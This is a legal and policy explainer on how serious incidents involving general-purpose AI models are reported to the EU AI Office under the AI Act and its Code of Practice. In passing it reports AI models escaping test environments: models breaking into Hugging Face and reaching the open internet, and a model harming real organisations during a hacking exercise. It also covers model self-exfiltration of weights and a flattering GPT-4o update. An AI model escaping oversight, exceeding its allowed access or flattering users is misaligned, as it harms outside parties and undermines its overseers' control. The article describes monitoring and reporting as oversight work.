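# How serious AI incidents are reported to the EU AI Office, and why the reports stay confidential

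## The duty, the regulator and the companies it binds

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. One chapter concerns the models inside those products. Its Article 55 requires the companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The companies file these reports in confidence.

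### Which models the duty covers

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many different products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Every provider has basic duties, such as documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Only providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must also report serious incidents.

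In its questions and answers on systemic risk, the European Commission describes it as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) gives examples of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

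Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the test in Article 51. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Since a company usually knows the size of a training run before it starts, the notice can be due well before the model is finished.

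A provider can contest the label by submitting arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the test. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises it. It must then judge the model's capabilities or impact by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. If a model is below the threshold and has not been designated, Article 55 does not require its provider to report to the AI Office, even if the model has caused a serious incident.

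Under Article 52(6), the Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The public should therefore be able to learn which models the reporting duty covers, even though it will not see the reports.

The Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Before doing so, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, whom the AI Office can contact in the provider's place. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they lose that exemption once the model presents systemic risk.

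The Act's wording gives some support both to covering models that a company keeps for its own use and to excluding them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. However, Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act, and that companies cannot assume otherwise.

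### What Article 55(1)(c) requires, and of whom it speaks

One clause sets out the duty. A provider must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

The provider therefore has three obligations. It must keep track of incidents as they come to light and develop, so simply waiting for complaints is probably not enough. It must document the incidents, and it must report the information to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities, the bodies in each member state that apply the Act. Article 55 does not specify when a national report is appropriate.

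A serious incident is one that leads to a death or another of the harms listed in Article 3(49). The provider must report only "relevant" information about it, which leaves the company considerable discretion over what to include. But the word "possible" before "corrective measures" seems to broaden the duty, because its natural reading is that a provider should tell the regulator about repairs it is still considering as well as those it has made.

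Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no limit in hours or days. The deadlines companies work to come from a voluntary code.

Providers file their reports through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they must use the same platform to notify the AI Office of a new model with systemic risk. Under Article 55(3), the Act's confidentiality rules cover everything the AI Office obtains this way, including trade secrets.

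### The AI Office

Under the Act, the AI Office has no legal existence separate from the European Commission. Article 3(47) defines it as a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. A company that reports an incident to the AI Office is therefore reporting to the EU's executive, which also proposes EU laws and negotiates EU trade agreements.

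The Commission is also the only enforcer for general-purpose models. A national authority may receive a copy of an incident report, but it cannot take action against the provider under Article 55.

The AI Office gets outside help from the Scientific Panel, which has 60 experts according to the European Commission, and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it appointed as its lead scientific adviser. The Office has also opened a secure tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a channel for firms that build products on someone else's model, so it can learn of an incident from someone other than the provider.

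The AI Office's weak point is staffing. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) called the unit for models with systemic risk small and the Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In July 2026 the EU's legislators added a sentence to the Act under which the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but it leaves the budgetary procedure unaffected and so guarantees no particular sum. With so few staff, the Office will probably rely heavily on what companies choose to write in their reports.

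### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is too brief to serve as the basis for a reporting system, and most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants over three rounds of consultation, including companies, academics, civil society groups and member states. The Code's first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers. The third, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk and contains the commitments on serious incidents.

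Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may withdraw its signature at any time. In practice, Signatories agree to the Code's deadlines, which define "without undue delay" in days, and to its list of what counts as "relevant information". The Commission is formally correct that the Code adds nothing to the law and only shows providers one way to meet duties they already have.

In return, a Signatory gets an easier relationship with its regulator. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether Signatories keep to the Code, and says they will enjoy "increased trust". Signatories are not immune from enforcement, however. Following a harmonised standard (a technical norm from one of Europe's standards bodies) creates a legal presumption that a provider complies with the duties the standard covers, but following a code of practice does not. Providers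 may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard is published, and the Commission may still find their evidence unconvincing.

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duty under Article 55(1)(c). It must show that it complies by "other adequate means" and tell the AI Office what they are. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code, and warns that such providers may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory that took a month to report a death would not be in breach of the Code, but it would have to explain why it interpreted "undue delay" so much more loosely than the Code does.

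### Who has signed

The European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), listed 21 full Signatories in September 2026. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but that chapter contains the incident commitments, so they apply to xAI as they do to the full Signatories.

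The list on the European Commission's page has shrunk since an earlier copy, which had 28 names plus xAI. Eight small organisations, including Lawise and Humane Technology, no longer appear, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission gives no reasons on the page. The departures make little difference to incident reporting, because the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, and all the large developers on the earlier list are still there.

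The official page lists the companies that signed but not those that refused. The best-known company to refuse is Meta. Kroet (2025), reporting on the first 26 Signatories in August 2025, noted that Meta had said it would not sign, and Christoph still described it in May 2026 as the most prominent company outside the Code. No large Chinese developer is on the list either; Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all absent. A company missing from the list has not necessarily refused to sign, and Article 55 still applies to it if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

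### When the rules took effect, and what changed in 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. During that year, a provider that failed to report a serious incident was breaking the law, but the AI Office could only approach it informally. The Commission had also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith that year if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

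Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines. It may soon make its first serious use of these powers. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about AI agents that had hacked outside firms, and that formal investigations could open that month.

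The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the enforcement powers began. The amendment left the reporting duty unchanged. It kept the wording of the definition of a serious incident, Articles 51 to 55, the confidentiality rules in Article 78, and the Commission's powers and fines over model providers in Articles 91 to 93 and 101.

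Under one Omnibus change that affects the Code, the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by an implementing act, a formal legal measure. Instead, it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes that assessment. Legislators said they made the change because such codes have "limited legal effect". The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers to inspect companies and penalise them over AI *systems*, which are separate from its powers over models.

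### The separate duty in Article 73

Many summaries of the Act confuse Article 55(1)(c) with Article 73, which binds providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. These providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. They must report as soon as they establish that their system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither article contains the 72-hour deadline that summaries often cite. Article 73 will matter little for some time, because the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.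 Once these rules apply, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will, in most cases, send its Article 73 report to the AI Office under a new Article 75(1a), and the Office will pass the information on to a national authority. If that model also presents systemic risk, one incident could oblige the company to report to the AI Office under both articles, within a set number of days under Article 73 but only "without undue delay" under Article 55.

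## What counts as a serious incident

Articles 55 and 73 rely on the same definition, in Article 3(49) of the Act. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these outcomes:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
- someone breaches an obligation in EU law that exists to protect fundamental rights;
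- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

A company therefore has to ask whether something went wrong with an AI system, and whether one of the listed harms followed from it.

The fullest official explanation of these words is in the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which the Commission published in September 2025 for providers of high-risk systems. Its fourth paragraph expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models, so for those models it can serve only as an analogy. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version since. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the text as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that takes account of the 2026 amendments. The Commission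 has little reason to hurry, because Article 73 does not yet apply.

Providers of models with systemic risk already have to apply the same definition, and the Commission published a separate reporting template for them on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields correspond to the information the Code requires.

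### The four kinds of harm

Harm to health has the lowest threshold. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer, and psychological disease that keeps a person from significant life activities. Harm to one person is enough, so a model with very many users could have many reportable cases, if the company can find them.

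The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples include the loss of unrecoverable patient records and the destruction of a power substation that would take years to replace. A cyberattack that blacked out a city for a day but left the equipment intact would probably not meet this threshold, though it could still count as a serious incident if someone died. If a company cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent, the Commission still wants an initial report.

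The fundamental-rights category is the only one that omits the word "serious". Read literally, it could cover a single unlawful use of one person's data, since data protection is a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission rejects that reading in the draft and would limit reports to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes applicants by ethnicity. It fears that a broader rule would produce too many reports that require no action. The argument is sensible, but the Act contains no such limit, and a court could prefer the literal reading.

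In judging whether property damage is serious, the Commission mainly considers whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose. The cost of the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but it is not decisive. Other factors include the effect on people's livelihoods and whether the property can be restored. For environmental damage, the factors include its extent, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

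The draft's passage on property does not address data or software, which is an awkward omission because AI agents act mostly on computers. An agent that wipes the only copy of a firm's files has done serious harm to property if files count as property, but if only physical things count, the deletion would have to qualify as a serious incident through one of the other harms.

Euractiv's French-language news report *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also describes the law as not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. The article *AI Act incident notification* similarly criticises how the Act treats seriousness, comparing it with a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

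### A definition for systems and a duty on models

Article 3(49) covers incidents involving an AI *system*, but Article 55 requires the provider of a *model* to report them. A company turns a model into a system by adding an interface, tools and permissions to act.

On the better reading of Article 55(1)(c), a model's provider would report when a system goes wrong and the model contributed to the harm, even if another company built the system. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading because it describes a serious incident that "the development or use of the model" has caused. On a very strict reading, a model alone could never have a serious incident, but a court is unlikely to accept this because Article 55(1)(c) would then apply to almost nothing.

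*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) ties Signatories' reporting deadlines to harms that "the involvement of their model" directly or indirectly led to. A Signatory must also report when it has no proof of the causal link but suspects it "with reasonable likelihood".

A second problem is that the Act does not define "incident". In the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. It gives examples such as misclassification, downtime and unexpected behaviour, and says companies should not distinguish strictly between the two terms.

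Suppose, however, that a criminal asks a model to write ransomware and the model does it well. This is a deviation if the company trained the model to refuse. But if the company never tried to prevent such use, the model arguably worked as designed, so on this narrow reading the company with the weaker safeguards would have less to report. The OECD's definition avoids that result by covering harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems. The Commission aims to align the Act's reporting with the OECD's framework where it can, and the Code's reference to a model's "involvement" also seems wide enough to include misuse.

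### How far "indirectly" reaches

Under the draft guidance, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. This applies even if someone else's decision came between the incident and the harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result, and the wrong treatment harms the patient. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable and the lender refuses a loan.

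The chain from error to harm can be longer with a general-purpose model. For example, a developer sells access to its model to a software firm, which builds an assistant and sells it to a hospital, where a nurse follows the assistant's advice. If a patient is harmed and the harm might not have occurred without the model's error, the developer has a reportable incident, though it may be the last company in the chain to hear of it.

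The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* would count harm as a serious incident only if it arises when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

This limit suits a product with instructions and one intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and its developer has often considered carefully how people might misuse it. The Code requires every Signatory to assess the risks of large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and attacks with biological or chemical weapons. A Signatory that has done this could hardly argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. The limit would therefore exclude much less for these models than for, say, a program that analyses X-rays.

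### Cybersecurity breaches and stolen weights

The Code (Samwald et al.) has a reporting category that is not in the Act's definition, the "serious cybersecurity breach", with a five-day deadline. It includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. Exfiltration here means that an unauthorised person or the model itself accesses the weights or moves them out of secure storage.

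Many breaches would already qualify as serious incidents under the Act. An attack might destroy a firm's machines, expose the medical records of thousands of people or lead to a death in hospital. In those cases the Code only adds a reporting deadline.

Theft of a model's weights is harder to fit into the definition. Copying the file leaves the original in working order, so the company has suffered no serious harm to property under the Commission's usability test. If a human intruder took the file, it is also doubtful that any AI system had an incident, because the failure was in the company's security and not in anything the model did. A lawyer might argue that the thief infringed intellectual property, which the Charter protects, but that argument seems weak, particularly if the Commission wants only large-scale infringements reported. The case for a serious incident is somewhat stronger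 if the model copied itself out, since the system then plainly behaved in an unplanned way, but even that might not lead to any of the four harms.

The Code's glossary suggests that a Signatory does not have to report such a theft. Where the Code uses a term that Article 3 of the Act defines, the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation. Commitment 9, which covers reporting, concerns "serious incidents", a term that Article 3 defines. On this reading, the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause a harm listed in that definition.

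There are two arguments on the other side. The drafters named the exfiltration of weights specifically, presumably because they wanted it reported. Signatories also accept, in the Code's recitals, that they should interpret its commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A stolen frontier model in unknown hands is close to a central example of that risk.

The narrow reading is probably legally correct. Since the Code adds nothing to the law, the Commission would struggle to fine a company under Article 55(1)(c) for not reporting an event outside Article 3(49). It could still ask whether the theft exposed a failure to protect the model, which is a separate duty under Article 55. A Signatory that wants to keep the AI Office's trust has good reason to report the theft within five days and dispute the definition later.

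### Near misses

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. The Act has no such category. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident must lead to harm, and the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* confirms that the Act imposes no duty to report ordinary incidents. The OECD, by contrast, uses the term "AI hazard" for an event in which an AI system is potentially harmful.

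Under the Code, Signatories take near misses into account when they identify systemic risks. They must also reassess their Framework if a near miss suggests that the risks from one of their models are no longer acceptable. A serious incident report must include any connected patterns, such as data on earlier near misses, so the AI Office may not learn of those near misses until a serious incident has occurred.

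Luck can be the only difference between a near miss and a serious incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that reporting should depend on how much an event would teach governments about risk. Under this approach, model theft and loss of control would be reportable even when they cause no harm. The paper is about US state laws, but its argument applies equally to Article 3(49), which requires actual harm, as do most of the categories in those laws. The main drawback is the number of reports this would produce. Frontier models misbehave often in testing, and the AI Office is too small to study every blocked attempt, so a duty to report near misses would need its own threshold.

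### Models still under test

The most important dispute about scope is whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models. It became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend when models escape from tests.

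The argument that these duties don't cover unreleased models rests on the wording of the Act. Article 2(8) excludes work done before a model goes on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping at that stage from the definition of a general-purpose model. According to Recital 97, the duties on providers should apply once the model is on the market. In Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, Zhang Ying combines these provisions and concludes that the duties, including incident reporting, apply only after a model is placed on the market. On that reading, they would not cover a test model that escaped.

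Supporters of coverage rely on the idea of a model's lifecycle. In Commitment 9, Signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and a recital to the Code extends that lifecycle to development before market placement. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers the lifecycle to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

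This argument is partly circular. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the lifecycle duties apply once a model qualifies as a general-purpose model, and under Article 3(63) a model still in development does not yet qualify. The duties may apply retroactively to a model's development once the company releases it, but then an incident in March might become reportable only on release in September, which would be odd for a duty to report without undue delay.

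The lifecycle argument is much stronger where the company already sells a version of the model. According to PPC Land, the Commission treats everything a provider develops after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Code also defines "model" to include its most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. If OpenAI or Google removes the safeguards from a marketed model to test its hacking skills, the company is arguably still working with a model on the market. A model from a new pre-training run has no such link to a marketed model.

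Companies keep some models for their own staff and never sell them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, sets out how the Act could still cover these models. A company puts an AI system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, and a general-purpose model normally has to be part of such a system to be useful in-house. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties on models would then apply without any public release.

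Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems built on weaker models but exempted those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate the less dangerous systems and leave out the most capable. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies often run their strongest models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

This route has limits. Recital 97 also exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the Commission's guidelines quote the rule on integrated models without explaining its limits. Many of these models run in the United States for American staff, so the Act may not cover them, though Pistillo suggests that it might if employees in the EU use the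 output.

Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small controlled experiments from research meant to improve a product. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw, but not a model that helps build the company's next commercial model. Pistillo concedes that the boundary is unclear, and some purely scientific projects are enormous.

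Even on Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) exempts testing that takes place before anyone has put the model to use, inside the company or outside it. A new model in its first evaluations would therefore remain outside the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which might bring some cases back under the Act. A model that escapes onto the open internet is acting in the real world, but the company can reply that it never meant to test the model there.

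Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. This is plausible given the models involved. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Andrš notes that OpenAI's own technical report gave the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". If a marketed model takes part in an incident, its provider has a clear duty to assess the harm and report it if it is serious enough. If the internal model acts alone next time, the duty depends on the disputed arguments above, even though the damage to the victim could be identical.

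The Act probably covers a test version of a marketed model, and arguably covers a model that a company's staff in the EU use every day. It probably does not cover a wholly new model that the company is only testing. That exclusion is hard to defend as policy, because a company knows least about what a model can do when it first tests the model.

### Four invented cases

For example, a hospital in Belgium might use a dosing assistant that a software firm built on a model with systemic risk that is on the market. If the model misplaces a decimal point, a nurse gives the dose and the patient dies, that is a serious incident. The system malfunctioned in its intended use, and the patient would not have died otherwise. The nurse's role makes the causation indirect, but indirect causation still counts. The model's provider must report the incident to the AI Office even though it never dealt with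 the hospital.

At a bank, an agent running on the same model tries to delete the customer database while tidying up old files. The command fails because the agent lacks permission, and the bank loses nothing. The agent behaved in an unplanned way, but no listed harm followed, so Article 55 requires no report. This is a near miss for a Signatory, which should use what it learns in its risk assessment. The Signatory would also have to mention the episode if it was part of a pattern behind a later serious incident.

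If an intruder copies the weights of a marketed model from a provider's servers, but nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone, the provider may have grounds not to report the theft. If the provider has signed the Code, the theft fits the Code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach, for which the reporting deadline is five days. However, it fits none of the harms in Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident, and the Code gives that definition priority. A provider that hasn't signed the Code would have an even stronger argument for not reporting. If someone later used the stolen copy to cripple a hospital, the question would be whether the theft indirectly led to that harm.

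During a hacking test, an unreleased model might escape its isolated environment and delete the only copy of a Portuguese engineering firm's designs. The harm would seem serious if data counts as property, which the Commission has not settled. Whether the provider must report the incident would also depend on the model's history. If the model shares a pre-training run with a product already on sale, or if staff in the EU were using it for their work, the AI Office could make a good case that the provider must report. If the model came from a new training run and no one outside the test team had used it, the provider could rely on Article 2(8) to avoid reporting, and the firm might have to find out for itself what had deleted its files.

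## How providers detect and record incidents

In a recital to the Code, Samwald and colleagues explain that evidence of an incident is often scattered, and that a provider may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns what happened. Signatories therefore agree to collect relevant information before a serious incident occurs.

### Where the first signal comes from

For incident detection, Measure 9.1 of the Code refers Signatories to the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, which serve more broadly to check whether a model's risks remain acceptable after release. Signatories must consider these methods but may choose among them. For traffic on its own computers, a company can log inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, record breaches of its usage rules, and monitor the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer. It can collect reports from outsiders through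 feedback buttons, anonymous channels, incident forms and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws). It can also search public forums, software repositories and known malware for traces of its model.

A company that builds products on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model inside those products.

Measure 9.1 also requires every Signatory to review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must make it easier for users and downstream companies (those that build on the model) to report incidents to the provider or the authorities. They do this by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available", which does not clearly oblige a provider to create one.

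The invented case of the Belgian hospital shows why these outside sources matter. The provider's logs might contain the fatal answer, but it would look like many other answers about doses, and nothing in the text would show that a nurse acted on it or that the patient died. The provider would learn this only if the hospital told the software firm and the firm told the provider, or if a newspaper reported it. The provider can advertise its incident form, but the Code cannot make the hospital fill it in. If the provider has published the model's weights, it may not have the logs, because other people can run copies on their own machines.

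Measure 3.5 also requires Signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable marketed models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code exempts models it treats as no riskier than an established safe one. A Signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

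Outside testers can notice things the developer has not. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its report on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic's analysis followed in October.

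### Searching the company's own records

Measure 3.5 concerns models already on the market, but several of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Commitment 9 covers a model's whole lifecycle, so a Signatory also needs a way to monitor its evaluations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. These showed that models had made use of several faults in how test environments were set up, though none of the faults had led to outside systems being compromised.

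OpenAI also looks for problems in ordinary conversations. It writes on its alignment blog that it uses reasoning models as "AI judges" to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and to work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. This method can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after they occur, and only in conversations whose users let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

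Sometimes a provider's own staff see a failure first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before letting staff use it again.

Old records are hard to search mainly because there are so many of them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet from a test. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. This example supports Measure 9.1's instruction to read the news, because a competitor's disclosure can lead a provider to incidents in its own records.

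According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI agents Anthropic used for that review overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing as severe. This is some evidence that the method works, but four known cases are a small test, and a model may have blind spots when it reviews the conduct of related models.

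### Who decides that the model was involved

Once a signal arrives, the provider has to decide whether its model was involved. The Code's reporting deadlines run from the day a Signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. Establishing involvement takes less evidence than establishing causation. A provider might learn within a day that its model had advised the nurse, and then need a month to establish whether the advice killed the patient. If it already suspects a link with reasonable likelihood, it should not wait until the end of that month to report.

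The Code doesn't specify whose knowledge within a company counts as the provider's. Suppose the software firm writes to the provider's support desk, a contractor files the message as a complaint about accuracy, and a safety analyst opens it three weeks later. The provider could argue that it became aware of the model's role only when the analyst read the message. The AI Office could reply that the company had the information as soon as the message arrived. The AI Office would probably have the better argument, since otherwise a badly run support desk would give a company more time to report.

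Measure 8.1 requires Signatories to assign responsibility for managing the response to serious incidents. In the arrangement the Code presumes adequate, executives who also run the business that creates the risk, such as the head of research or product, have this responsibility. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work and must not run research or product development. A board committee or an independent body oversees the whole process.

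One practical reason for this is that the head of product can probably shut down a dangerous feature fastest. But it also puts someone with a commercial interest in charge of the response, so it matters a lot whether the risk officer sees the original signals or only other people's conclusions about them.

Outsiders have had little information about how companies handle these decisions. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers on incident reporting and government notification, citing Commitment 9 of the Code as a benchmark. Under "serious incident reporting frameworks" it recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies had disclosed much more about catching people who misuse their models. OpenAI alone had published eight reports on malicious use since February 2024.

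Companies' promises to notify governments were also limited, and they covered what a model could do rather than incidents that had happened. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its second-level safety standard. Google DeepMind said it would "aim" to share information about a model that posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

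Some companies revealed more in answers to the institute's survey. OpenAI said it had escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call, and that it could withdraw a model, as it had done when an update to GPT-4o proved too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most specific answer, reporting a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, at least one live drill in the past year and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. These are the companies' own descriptions, but an outsider can check a claim about a named commander or a drill much more easily than a general promise to respond quickly.

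OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the Framework it prepared under the Code, now gives a fuller account of how the company handles incidents. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then use an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the problem and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI also checks whether any law requires it to report the incident, and promises to do so by the deadline.

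The public summary doesn't identify the person or team that makes the reporting decision, and it places that decision after the investigation. Staff may well begin the legal analysis earlier, since OpenAI presents it as part of its response, but a company that finished its investigation first could easily miss a deadline that starts when it becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code, but the people who first spot an incident may work for the American company. If their knowledge didn't count as the provider's, the deadline could depend on when someone notified the Irish company.

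### Staff who raise concerns

An employee may know that a manager has dismissed a real incident. Measure 8.3 requires Signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include staff using the internal reporting channels, the company acting on what they report, and the company informing workers of its whistleblower policy every year.

Another indicator of a good culture is that the Signatory does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, poor evaluations and a hostile workplace. Since this is only an indicator, one breach would not automatically mean that the Signatory had broken its commitment. It also concerns systemic risks, so it may not protect an employee who reports a single death with no wider implications.

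The EU's whistleblower directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, provides stronger legal protection. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the Code leaves those rights intact.

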